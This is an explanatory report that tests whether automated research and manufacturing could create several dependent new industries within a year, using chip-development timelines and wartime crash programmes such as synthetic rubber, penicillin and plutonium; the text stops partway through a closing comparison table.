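# Automated research and manufacturing, and whether they could create new industries several times a year

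## What the claim says and what would count as meeting it

Automated research and manufacturing means that machines invent a product, build the factory for it and run the factory. Parts of this already exist. NIST's *Autonomous laboratories*, a page by the US standards institute, describes laboratories in which algorithms choose which samples to make and how to measure them, using each result to plan the next experiment. Industrial robots weld and assemble products. Some researchers expect technology to advance much faster once AI systems and robots can do all of the work, because each new technology can be used to make the next. The boldest version is that new industries could appear one after another within a year.

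### One turn of the loop

The research and production loop is the cycle in which people or machines invent a technology, manufacture it at volume and then use it to invent and manufacture the next one. In the chip industry, for example, the American company Nvidia designs chips and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the chips with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Suppose TSMC makes faster chips, and a data centre uses them to run design software that was too slow to be useful on older chips. Engineers or AI systems then use that software to design a more precise lithography machine. Suppliers make its mirrors and light source, ASML assembles it, and TSMC installs it and prints better chips, which go into the next data centre.

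A generation is one full turn of the loop, from the start of research to volume production. More computing power speeds up the design work, but much of the remaining time is waiting that is harder to shorten. The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant or machine and getting output from it. The ramp-up is the period after that, when a new production line goes from its first units to its planned volume and quality. The lithography machine and the plant around it are capital goods, meaning machines, buildings and infrastructure used to produce other things. The loop can supply its own inputs only because its products include better capital goods.

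### Three claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that existing production could double within a year. Binder (2026) defends a version of this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He takes the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, supposes that robots do all the work, and finds that output could double roughly every year. This growth rate is the economy's self-reproduction rate (economists call it the von Neumann growth rate), the fastest the economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder assumes the production methods of 2017 and no further inventions. After ten years, such an economy would be about a thousand times larger and could still be making only familiar goods, including robots. Binder doubts that technology would stand still for that long, but his calculation doesn't assume any new industries.

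A different claim is that many new industries could start in the same year. This could happen if enough projects were under way, even if each one took many years. If every new industry needed ten years of preparation and firms began three projects each year, then after the first decade three industries would open every year, with thirty always in preparation. A workforce of AI researchers large enough to pursue thousands of projects at once could greatly increase the number of industries opening each year without reducing the time each one takes to prepare.

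The serial claim is much harder to meet because several industries must arise within a year, each depending on the one before, so their development times add up. With three industries, each has about four months for research, testing, building equipment and ramping up production. Some of this work can overlap, since designers can start on the second good using a prototype of the first while the first factory is still ramping up. But the more work that can go ahead without the earlier industry's output, the closer the case comes to industries starting side by side. A fair test is whether the second industry could have reached volume production in the same year if the first had never opened. If it could have, the two were not in series.

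An economy can double quickly without creating new industries in quick succession, and the reverse is also possible. A new industry can be small compared with the whole economy, so three could appear one after another in a year when total output grew by only a few percent. How fast robots can copy themselves matters to the serial claim only indirectly, because each new industry needs equipment.

### A test for a new industry

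To count as new, an industry has to make a kind of good that nobody has made commercially before, rather than a better or cheaper version of something already on sale. It has to have its own production equipment and suppliers, and its output has to reach a volume set before research on the good begins, on a standing production line. For machines between the size of a person and the size of a car, 100,000 a year is a reasonable figure. For a drug or a material, the figure would be in doses or tonnes. Any such number is a convention, but without one a pilot line would count as an industry. Physical units are a safer measure than sales because, as Binder points out, full automation would upend the prices that sales figures rely on. The time to create an industry is measured from the start of research on the good to the day the line reaches the set volume.

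Cars are a clear case of a new industry. Motor vehicles for private buyers were a new kind of good in the late nineteenth century, and they have their own assembly plants and parts makers. The industry now makes more than 60 million cars a year, according to the researcher Carl Shulman in his June 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

Humanoid robots are a borderline case. A walking machine that can take over a human workplace is arguably a new kind of good, though one could also call it an industrial robot with legs. Binder notes that its parts resemble those of a car (motors, batteries, electronics, sensors), which counts against its having separate suppliers. Robot hands are the exception, because a separate supply industry could well grow up around them. Shulman told Patel that manufacturers make them only in very small runs, partly because the software to control them is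 missing. Humanoids did not meet the volume requirement in May 2025, when Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) put the number ever produced at fewer than 100,000. They would qualify with steady production of 100,000 a year and dedicated makers of hands and joints.

The condition about equipment matters more than it may seem. *New technology takes users from quantum dot to manufacturing* (Hall, 2020) reports on Artificial Chemist 2.0, an automated system that goes from a customer's request for a custom quantum dot (a tiny semiconductor crystal) through the research to the start of manufacture in less than an hour. The result is a new variety of a known good, made with existing equipment. The serial claim would be of no interest if such varieties counted, because it would already have been true in 2020.

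### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum rate at which an economy can grow when its products are also its inputs. Binder applies this method to the American tables. In the late 1940s, von Neumann also showed, as a matter of logic, how a machine with a description of itself could build a copy and give the description to that copy.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, added research to the picture. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it, and work on pressing problems such as those of medicine "would make giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but allowed that he might be wrong.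 The volume's editor noted that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gives the best-known form of the argument, which is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design still better machines.

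In 1980, engineers in a NASA study sketched a factory on the Moon that would mine lunar soil and use it to build more factories. In 1986, Eric Drexler proposed a self-replicating machine at the scale of molecules. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe his "assembler" as something like a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside for building copies of itself. After Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson asked what ordinary growth theory implies once machines can replace workers as well as assist them.

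Shulman combined these strands into a dated sequence. In his account to Patel, AI systems first use up the quick gains in software. They then direct human workers through headsets and convert the car industry to making robots. At its present tonnage, the industry could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. The stock of robots doubles in less than a year at first, and later in months. In 2024 he pointed out to 80,000 Hours, in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that world output once took on the order of a thousand years to double and now takes a couple of decades, so there are precedents for a further shortening.

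Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, gave the physical half its current name in 2025. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth of physical production once automated factories can build more automated factories. Forethought's researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill have since discussed doubling times as short as a week, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

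The serial claim itself is hard to attribute to any one author. Good's monthly strides match its pace, but they are in science and involve no factories. Shulman describes doublings within months, but of robots, which may improve along the way but remain robots. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes nearest in wording, with "many new technologies in rapid succession", but at a slower pace. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives Forethought's estimate as a century of technological progress in under ten years. None of these amounts to three dependent industries in twelve months. People who make the serial claim in conversation are probably combining Good's pace with Shulman's robots.

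### Software, chip designs and chip plants

The loop's speed depends a good deal on which part of it is running. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three ways AI could speed up its own progress and gives rough estimates for each. The last column of the table shows how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it) before it reached physical limits.

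| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, each loop alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to fit new technology into plants, then many months to print chips | about 65% | about 6 factors of ten |
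| Chip production | Building and running chip plants, with the mining and transport behind them | Years, to build new plants | about 80% | about 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

Software comes first in this scheme because AI companies can automate their own work most easily and because the delay is shortest. Shulman also explained to Patel that better software can run on every chip already in service, while a better chip design helps only the chips made after it. Production comes last because it needs robots capable of tasks ranging from mining ore to operating the finished plant.

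The chances in the table depend on whether doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output, in which case progress accelerates. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is why the odds are near even. For production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so if their design also improves at all, output more than doubles. With all three loops running, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent. It calls its numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

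Acceleration, though, only means that each turn is shorter than the last. How soon a turn fits into four months depends on how long the first one takes and how quickly later ones shorten. Suppose the first turn took three years. If each later turn took 10% less time than the one before, 21 turns and almost 27 years would pass before one fitted into four months. If each took half as long as the one before, only four turns and less than six years would pass. Both loops accelerate, but only the second makes the serial claim relevant to the near future.

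Forethought expects the fast loops to help speed up the slow ones. In its fastest scenario, AI software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting systems find ways to shorten chip design and plant construction before software progress runs out. It adds that the slowest components need not set the pace, since much AI progress comes from the quicker ones. That is a good reply for AI capabilities, but it works less well for new industries. A smarter model can run on old chips, but a product that needs its own equipment has to wait for that equipment, however quickly the product was designed. Software can shorten the wait by finding a plant design that is faster to build or a process that needs fewer special machines, and the main open question is by how much. Today, even the quickest of the three loops would barely fit the serial claim, because Forethought estimates that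 training a new leading model takes about three months, which would use up most of a four-month generation before any factory work began.

80,000 Hours says an industrial explosion is limited by the minimum time needed to build an entire production loop of solar panels, chip plants and robots. A single new industry can build less than that because it can buy power and control chips from existing plants, but it still needs a source for any inputs that nobody makes yet.

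### The order of the estimate

Testing the serial claim requires estimating how long a generation lasts and how fast production capacity can grow to supply it. The report starts estimating the length from today's electronics industry, where the duration of each stage is known. Crash programmes and the fastest new industries on record then give an idea of how far money and urgency have shortened such stages. The report next covers research and its returns, meaning how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It then covers tests, prototypes and production start-up, which take time even when the design is perfect.

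The estimate of capacity growth starts with the self-reproduction rate of a fully automated industry. The build-up from today's robots, chip plants and power supply is separate and slower, and depends partly on the energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce the energy spent building it. Demand, regulation and the work that still needs people can each keep growth below what the machines could achieve. Better technology raises growth, partly through the experience curve, the regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. It comes last in the estimate because its effect depends on how many times the loop has already run.

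## Timing one generation of electronics today

A leading computer chip takes roughly two and a half to four and a half years to go from specification to volume shipment, even when it uses an existing manufacturing process and plant. Developing a new process and building a plant for it takes longer, and the lithography machines in the newest plants took more than thirty years to develop. Creating several new industries a year, one after another, would require generations of about four months.

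### From specification to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into thirteen stages. Engineers first decide what the chip is for and set targets for its speed, size and power use, then plan its main blocks and the links between them. They describe the behaviour of each block in code. During verification, other engineers simulate this code with millions of random inputs to find mistakes. Software then turns the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and wires them together. After final checks, the designers send the layout to the chip maker, a step called tape-out.

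Published durations usually cover all of these steps together. Tom's Hardware gives a year and a half to two years for a custom chip designed from scratch, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years for a high-performance chip on a leading process. Verification takes about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which surveyed 604 people working on chips and programmable logic. Based on these figures, verification would last 9 to 18 months, though much of it overlaps with other design work. Most projects in the survey were behind schedule.

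OpenAI's recent chip, Jalapeño, shows how fast design can now go. It runs language models that have already been trained on other hardware. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and the chip company Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a longer time, about 16 months, because it dates the start of design work to mid-2024, when hiring for the team began, and tape-out to November 2025. That is still very fast, but it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, because Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one custom chip to the next, according to Tom's Hardware, and Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the code in most modern designs is new.

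The summary line of OpenAI's announcement gives nine months from "design to production", but the main text counts the nine months only up to tape-out, before any chips had been made.

### From tape-out to shipment

The chip maker next produces the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. It prints the layers onto silicon wafers in thousands of processing steps, which take three to four months according to Wong and colleagues. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2-nanometre chips, the newest kind in volume production. (The "nanometre" names label successive processes and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Packaging then joins the processor to its memory, and testing sorts good chips from bad ones.

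Shan and colleagues report that in late August 2026 the Jalapeño team had been working with real chips for about three months. The first samples therefore arrived roughly six months after tape-out. Wafer processing would take three to four months of that, leaving two or three months for masks, packaging and any time in queues.

The first version of a chip is rarely good enough to sell. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that 5% of chip respondents reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The historical figure was around 30%, Siemens' Harry Foster says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, but Siemens changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, which makes the longer comparison less reliable. Most corrections need new masks and another trip through the plant, so a single one would use up nearly all of a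 four-month generation. OpenAI already had a second version of Jalapeño in the plant in August, with about 25% more performance per watt.

Volume production also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that a chip now takes about a year after tape-out to reach a commercial yield on an advanced process, compared with three to six months on older ones. Nvidia's latest AI chip, Rubin, took slightly less time. Shan and colleagues report that its packaged design taped out in October 2025 and that complete systems began to reach customers ten months later, in August 2026.

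OpenAI plans to deploy its first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. On this schedule, the chips would enter use about 13 months after tape-out and reach high volume after about two years. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, the steps after tape-out would still have taken more than a year.

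Jalapeño's full schedule runs from the middle of 2024 to some point in 2027, which is between two and a half and three and a half years. An interview on the industry site SemiWiki gives a slower schedule for new chips in general, with two to three years from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to production.

### Building a phone around the chip

A phone maker can buy its parts from existing suppliers, so the phone takes less time. Engineers usually make three rounds of trial phones. The engineering validation build is a small batch that shows whether the parts work together. The design validation build uses near-final materials and tools, and engineers drop, soak and heat the phones to see whether they survive. In the production validation build, the factory makes phones on the real production line to check whether its workers and machines can maintain the planned speed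 and quality.

Phone makers seldom publish their schedules. As a rule of thumb, each build takes one to three months, including tests, so the three builds take three to nine months. The concept and early prototypes would add about six months, for a total of nine to 15 months.

Much of this time is spent waiting. Vernon, in *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, writes that a mould or die can take months to arrive, even though a machine can often cut the steel within hours. A certification test at an American laboratory can also have a lead time of months, though the test itself runs for hours. Faster suppliers could cut these delays without any new technology. But a phone that needs a new processor can't ship until that processor is ready, and work on it starts years earlier.

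### Adding a process and a plant

All the times so far assume that a suitable plant exists. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". TSMC was already pressing its builders and equipment suppliers to move faster because customers wanted more chips than it could make. It had finished the building for its second Arizona plant by then but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

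Developing the manufacturing process also takes years. *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, October 2021) reported that TSMC had scheduled its 2-nanometre process for 2025. The process reached volume production in the last quarter of that year, at least four years after TSMC had set the date, and the research had begun even earlier. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the final year before volume production usually goes to "risk production", in which the plant makes chips while still improving the process. Modest variants take time too. TSMC introduced N3X, a version of its 3-nanometre process for fast computing, in 2023, qualified it in 2024 and brought it to volume production in 2025, according to its annual report for 2025.

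Rapidus, a young Japanese chip maker, has tried to go faster, partly by using a process derived from one that IBM announced in 2021. Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to New York in 2023 and 2024 to learn it. According to Converge Digest, Rapidus broke ground on its plant in September 2023, received its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in December 2024 and started its first wafers in June 2025. It had working transistors twelve days later. Rapidus is aiming for mass production in 2027, at least 17 months after the transistors worked and six years after IBM's announcement.

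Existing plants can switch to a new generation of chips much sooner. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and the newsletter Global Semi Research reports that one such project should add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. The project saves time because the clean rooms and trained staff are already there.

### Where the months go

The table sorts the stages by what takes up most of the time. Many of them overlap, so adding their durations would overstate the total time.

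| Stage | Current duration | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, chip design and layout | 1.5 to 3 years, including verification | Thinking |
| Verification | About half of project time | Thinking, with a lot of computing |
| Masks, packaging and first tests | 2 to 3 months (inferred from Jalapeño) | Physical work |
| Wafer processing | 3 to 4 months | Waiting |
| Correcting a faulty first version | Another pass through the plant, 3 to 4 months | Waiting |
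| Reaching a commercial yield | About a year from tape-out on advanced processes | Physical work |
| Trial builds of a phone | 3 to 9 months (rule of thumb) | Physical work |
| Moulds and certification | Up to several months each | Waiting |
| Building a chip plant | 2 to 3 years | Physical work |
| Ramping up a chip plant | 1 to 2 years | Physical work |

A wafer spends a good part of those months waiting for a machine or for the rest of its batch. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time throughout. According to van Gerven, it promises 50 days where 120 are typical, and 15 days for urgent orders. If it can deliver the 15 days, seven-eighths of the usual time isn't needed to make a chip. But Rapidus is a newcomer that has not yet begun commercial production. Tom's Hardware also notes that handling wafers one at a time lowers the output of some machines and makes the equipment more complex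 and expensive. A plant that rushes every order would need more machines to make the same number of chips.

Yield is harder to classify. Engineers have to work out why chips fail, and AI could do much of that analysis in minutes, but the data come from real wafers. Engineers also have to try each process change in the plant to learn whether it helped.

### How new chips can appear every year

A generation takes about three years, but Nvidia brings out new AI chips every year by working on about three generations at once.

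In June 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would release its Blackwell chip later that year, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). So Nvidia was already developing Rubin before it had rolled out Blackwell, and Rubin systems reached customers at least 26 months after Huang's announcement. Analysts told Fortune (2024) that production problems had delayed Blackwell by at least a quarter.

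TSMC's processes overlap in the same way. Its 2-nanometre process entered volume production in late 2025, when engineers were already working on a successor, A14, planned for 2028. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* schedules a further version, A13, for 2029. SemiWiki reports that the company is also ramping up five phases of its 2-nanometre plants within one year. Expanding in parallel gives it much more capacity but doesn't make any one phase quicker to build.

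The overlap slows the research and production loop because it limits how much one chip can help with designing the next. Rubin's designers started without Blackwell computers because none were available yet. They could use Blackwell for later work such as verification, but they made the early decisions on older machines. A chip released today can help with the whole of a design only if that design starts today, and the resulting chip will ship in about three years. By the test for dependent industries, much of the work on Nvidia's yearly chips is parallel rather than sequential.

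### How chips help to design their successors

Computers have helped design computers for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, technicians cut chip layouts by hand from sheets of red film, and one slip of the knife could ruin weeks of work. Software took over the drawing and later the choice and placement of logic gates, so engineers can now design chips with billions of transistors. Design time didn't fall sharply, though, because companies used the software to build more complicated chips. Wong and colleagues put the growth in complexity at about 50% a year and the growth in design productivity at about 20%. At those rates, the work in each new design would rise by a quarter every year (1.5 divided by 1.2).

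AI has begun to take on more of that work. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has said that his engineers start hundreds of AI agents that work overnight to verify the design and adjust its timing and area. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had shrunk one type of computing block on Jalapeño by 8% and another by 10%, but it hasn't published how many months the models saved. The project is still an example of AI helping to develop the hardware it runs on, since models running on Nvidia's chips helped to design a competitor to them.

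Other claims about speed come from people with a product to sell or an argument to make. Kapoor (2025) reports in *3D Chips*, a post on the blog of the design-software company Synopsys, that the company's customer Socionext completed two tape-outs of a stacked chip within seven months of starting the design. Chen (2026) argues in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that development could take a third as long as it does now, because design problems that used to take weeks to fix now often take days. That would shorten a three-year cycle to one year, which is still three times as long as the serial claim allows.

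Computational lithography has some of the largest measured time savings. The features on a chip are so small that light blurs them, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask so that the blurred result comes out right. Calculating the distortions takes an enormous amount of computing. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its cuLitho software could process in one night a mask that had previously taken two weeks, and in 2024 it reported speed-ups of 45 to 60 times in work with TSMC. In this way, Nvidia's chips help to make the masks for later chips. But speeding up a two-week step can shorten the schedule by at most two weeks each time the step occurs.

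The best-known claim about AI in chip design is disputed. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months. The system learned by trial and error and improved with practice on earlier chips. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's partly public code and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally produced better layouts.

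Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped the training too early. These objections are serious because practice was central to the original claim. The critics also fairly complained that outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Google's own chips, whose designs are secret. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand, adding a supplement in 2024. Google says that it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips, and that on one of them the wiring in the blocks the method arranged was about 6% shorter than in human layouts. This is evidence that the method is useful inside Google, but it doesn't settle whether the method beats the best ordinary software given equal resources.

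The dispute makes little difference to the length of a generation. If Google is right and the system saves two months, that is about a twentieth of a three-year project, and the wafers take as long to make as before.

### The decades behind extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Jalapeño is a new product from an existing industry. It uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, a type of memory used in other AI chips, and established packaging. The developers of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest layers of such chips, first had to create much of the industry it required.

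Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early images printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1986. In 1997 Intel and other American chip companies began funding development at three national laboratories. ASML delivered its first two prototypes to research centres in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010. TSMC didn't start volume production with EUV until 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita presented his images and 13 years after ASML delivered the first prototypes.

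The light caused much of the delay. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of the lenses in older machines. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and less than 3% is left after ten of them, so the source has to be very bright. ASML's machines make the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. It took the company until 2017 to demonstrate a 250-watt source, roughly what chip makers wanted for volume production. Zeiss in Germany had to learn to make extremely smooth mirrors, and other firms had to develop suitable lasers, masks and light-sensitive coatings.

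EUV took 33 years, but a determined programme with today's knowledge and better simulation would surely have finished sooner. Some of the delay came from chip makers finding ways to get more out of older machines, which made EUV less urgent, and from interruptions in research funding. However, designing the mirrors faster would not have helped much while the light source was too weak, and engineers had to run each improved source for long periods to learn how quickly its parts wore out. Even now that the machines work, a chip maker needs years to build a plant around them, and ASML can make only a limited number each year.

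## Comparing with the fastest new industries on record

Governments and companies that treated a new product as an emergency have gone from decision to volume production in about one to three years. That is far quicker than EUV lithography, which took decades, but even the fastest case took more than three times the four months that the serial claim allows. These short times depend heavily on which date is counted as the start.

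### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from 97% of its natural rubber, most of which went into tyres. The substitute was a German invention, Buna S. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, traces its chemistry to the nineteenth century and reports that the Germans had made considerable progress in using it for tyres by 1938. American firms already sold one of the two ingredients of Buna S, styrene, but had little experience of making the other, a gas called butadiene.

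The decision to go ahead is hard to date. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which claimed the American rights to Buna S, was planning a programme by November 1940. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) reports that the government banker Jesse Jones cancelled it in February 1941 because he thought the plants were a waste of public money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. In January 1942 the War Production Board set a target of 400,000 tons of rubber a year, which it had doubled by April.

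Construction then went quickly. At Institute, West Virginia, builders began the units that combine the two ingredients in August 1942 and had them running seven months later. At the peak, nearly 7,000 men worked there 12 hours a day, seven days a week, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The Polymer Science Learning Center puts national output at 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944.

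The supply of butadiene limited how fast the programme could move. Standard wanted to make it from petroleum by an untested process, and the government did not add more alcohol-based plants until May 1942, under pressure from farm states. All three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants opened in 1944 and fell short of theirs. By June 1944, alcohol had supplied three-quarters of the butadiene. Because the government paid for both routes at once, the programme did not have to rely on the petroleum plants, its planners' first choice.

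Field objects to calling the programme a miracle, and his criticism also applies to its timing. More than a year passed between the plan and the start of work on the butadiene plants because officials were reluctant. A more decisive government could have had its rubber sooner with the same chemistry and builders.

### Penicillin

Penicillin needed more research after the decision to manufacture it. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and by 1941 a team at Oxford had treated patients with the penicillin it produced, but could make only tiny amounts. That summer Howard Florey and Norman Heatley from the team flew to the United States and found help at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. The US Department of Agriculture had funded work on mould fermentation since 1916, according to Shao (2024), so the Americans already knew a lot about growing moulds.

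At first, producers grew the mould on the surface of liquid in thousands of flasks and milk bottles. The Peoria researchers looked for a better food for it, a more productive strain and a way to grow it throughout a deep tank, all at the same time. A by-product of corn processing proved to be a cheap and excellent food, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*. To find a better strain, the researchers tested moulds from kitchens, cheese factories and soil that army pilots had collected around the world. The best came from a melon in a Peoria market, MIT Technology Review reports. Time's *Penicillin Production* reports that growing the mould in tanks cut its shortest growth cycle from six days to three.

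The speed at which penicillin production grew depended on the move from flasks to tanks. The drug company Pfizer had used deep tanks to make gluconic acid, but using them for penicillin was risky. It bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn in early 1943 and gave its staff six months to convert it. They worked 16-hour days and, because new equipment was scarce, searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*. The plant opened on 1 March 1944 with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks. Occupational Health & Safety's *ACS Honors Pfizer for WWII Penicillin Innovation* (2008) says that Pfizer was soon making more penicillin in a month than it had in all of 1943.

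The total supply of penicillin rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. Treating a severe case of blood poisoning took about a million units, so the supply was enough for about 21,000 such patients in 1943 and 1.6 million in 1944.

### Plutonium

The wartime plutonium programme started from much newer science. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered the element in 1940. According to OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, scientists in Chicago began designing a full-scale reactor in June 1942 to produce plutonium, six months before Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Two weeks after that reaction, an army officer was already looking for a site, which turned out to be Hanford in Washington State.

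The chemical company DuPont began building the B Reactor there in October 1943. A pilot reactor in Tennessee started producing plutonium only the following month, and it was cooled by air, while the B Reactor would be cooled by water. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* puts the planned power of the new reactor at more than a million times that of Fermi's reactor. Workers loaded the fuel 11 months after construction began, and the reactor started up on 26 September 1944. The first plutonium left for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in February 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020). Plutonium from the reactor went into the bomb tested that July and the one that destroyed Nagasaki in August.

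No single step took up most of the 32 months from the start of design to the first shipment. Design and preparation took 16 months, construction almost 12, and producing and separating the first plutonium more than four. The builders saved time by starting before the pilot reactor had given results. The Manhattan Project also pursued enriched uranium, so it did not depend on plutonium alone for a bomb.

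### Messenger RNA vaccines

Vaccines made with messenger RNA (mRNA) are the fastest new industry on record. They carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. At the start of 2020, no country had licensed an mRNA product, but researchers had already made enough mRNA, and enough of the fatty particles that protect it, for small clinical trials.

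The German company BioNTech began work on a Covid-19 vaccine in mid-January 2020, within days of when the virus's genetic sequence was published, and soon partnered with Pfizer. Their main trial started in July, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine in December, 11 months after work began. Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or more, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

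Much of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* describes how companies ran trial phases together and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had ended. Pfizer committed up to $2 billion to equipment and supplies that would have been largely useless if the vaccine had failed. Companies usually avoid this risk by waiting for results, which is cheaper but slower.

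Designing the vaccine's genetic sequence took only days, so faster design would have saved very little time. Authorisation had to wait for the main trial, because enough volunteers had to catch Covid-19 in everyday life to show whether the vaccine prevented it. After that, manufacturing limited how quickly doses could be supplied. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Pfizer repeatedly lowered its delivery estimates in late 2020. Its engineers had increased the mRNA reaction from half a litre to as much as 128 litres. They avoided enlarging the mixers that form the fatty particles, since that might have changed the product, and instead ran up to eight sets of pumps and mixers side by side.

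By the end of March 2021, the United States had received more than 200 million doses of three vaccines, two of them based on mRNA, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. Pfizer and BioNTech had made 3 billion doses by the end of that year.

### Two programmes that failed

In June 1980, after a steep rise in oil prices, the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal, oil shale and similar materials. The law set goals of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Again, the basic science was old. Solo reports that a German company was ready to sell petrol made from coal by 1925. American officials had already paid for a study of the rubber programme, *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955* (Samuelson, 1976), to find lessons for new energy technology.

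At the start of 1983, companies were building only two major synthetic fuel plants, with a combined capacity of 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the 1987 goal. Both projects had begun before the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed, according to Resources' *Synfuels*. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement, although the corporation still had $14.9 billion available. Oil became cheaper, companies cancelled their projects, and the government closed the corporation in April 1986. Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* argues that Congress should have asked for knowledge rather than a fixed quantity of fuel.

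This failure is weak evidence about how fast engineers could have built the plants, because companies abandoned most of them. But it shows that a large budget and an official target can't replace an urgent need. Tyre makers in 1942 had almost nowhere else to get rubber, while drivers in 1985 could buy ordinary petrol.

The second failure came during the rubber emergency. In March 1942, Congress voted $45 million for a programme mainly to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains natural rubber. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers soon wanted their land back for more profitable crops. According to Field, they ploughed under most of the shrubs before the plants had yielded much rubber. The programme had wartime urgency and a proven product, but money could not make the plants grow in time.

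### Elapsed times and the test for a new industry

In the table, volume means 100,000 tons a year for rubber, enough penicillin for a million severe cases a year, the first shipment of plutonium, and 100 million doses of vaccine. These thresholds were chosen with hindsight, but output rose so steeply that other reasonable choices would move most of the dates by only a few months.

| Programme | Decision | First working unit | Volume production | Time from decision to volume |
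|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | January 1942 | May 1942, in small amounts | 1943 | 1 to 2 years |
| Penicillin | Mid-1941 | Flasks supplying the army, spring 1943 | 1944 | About 3 years |
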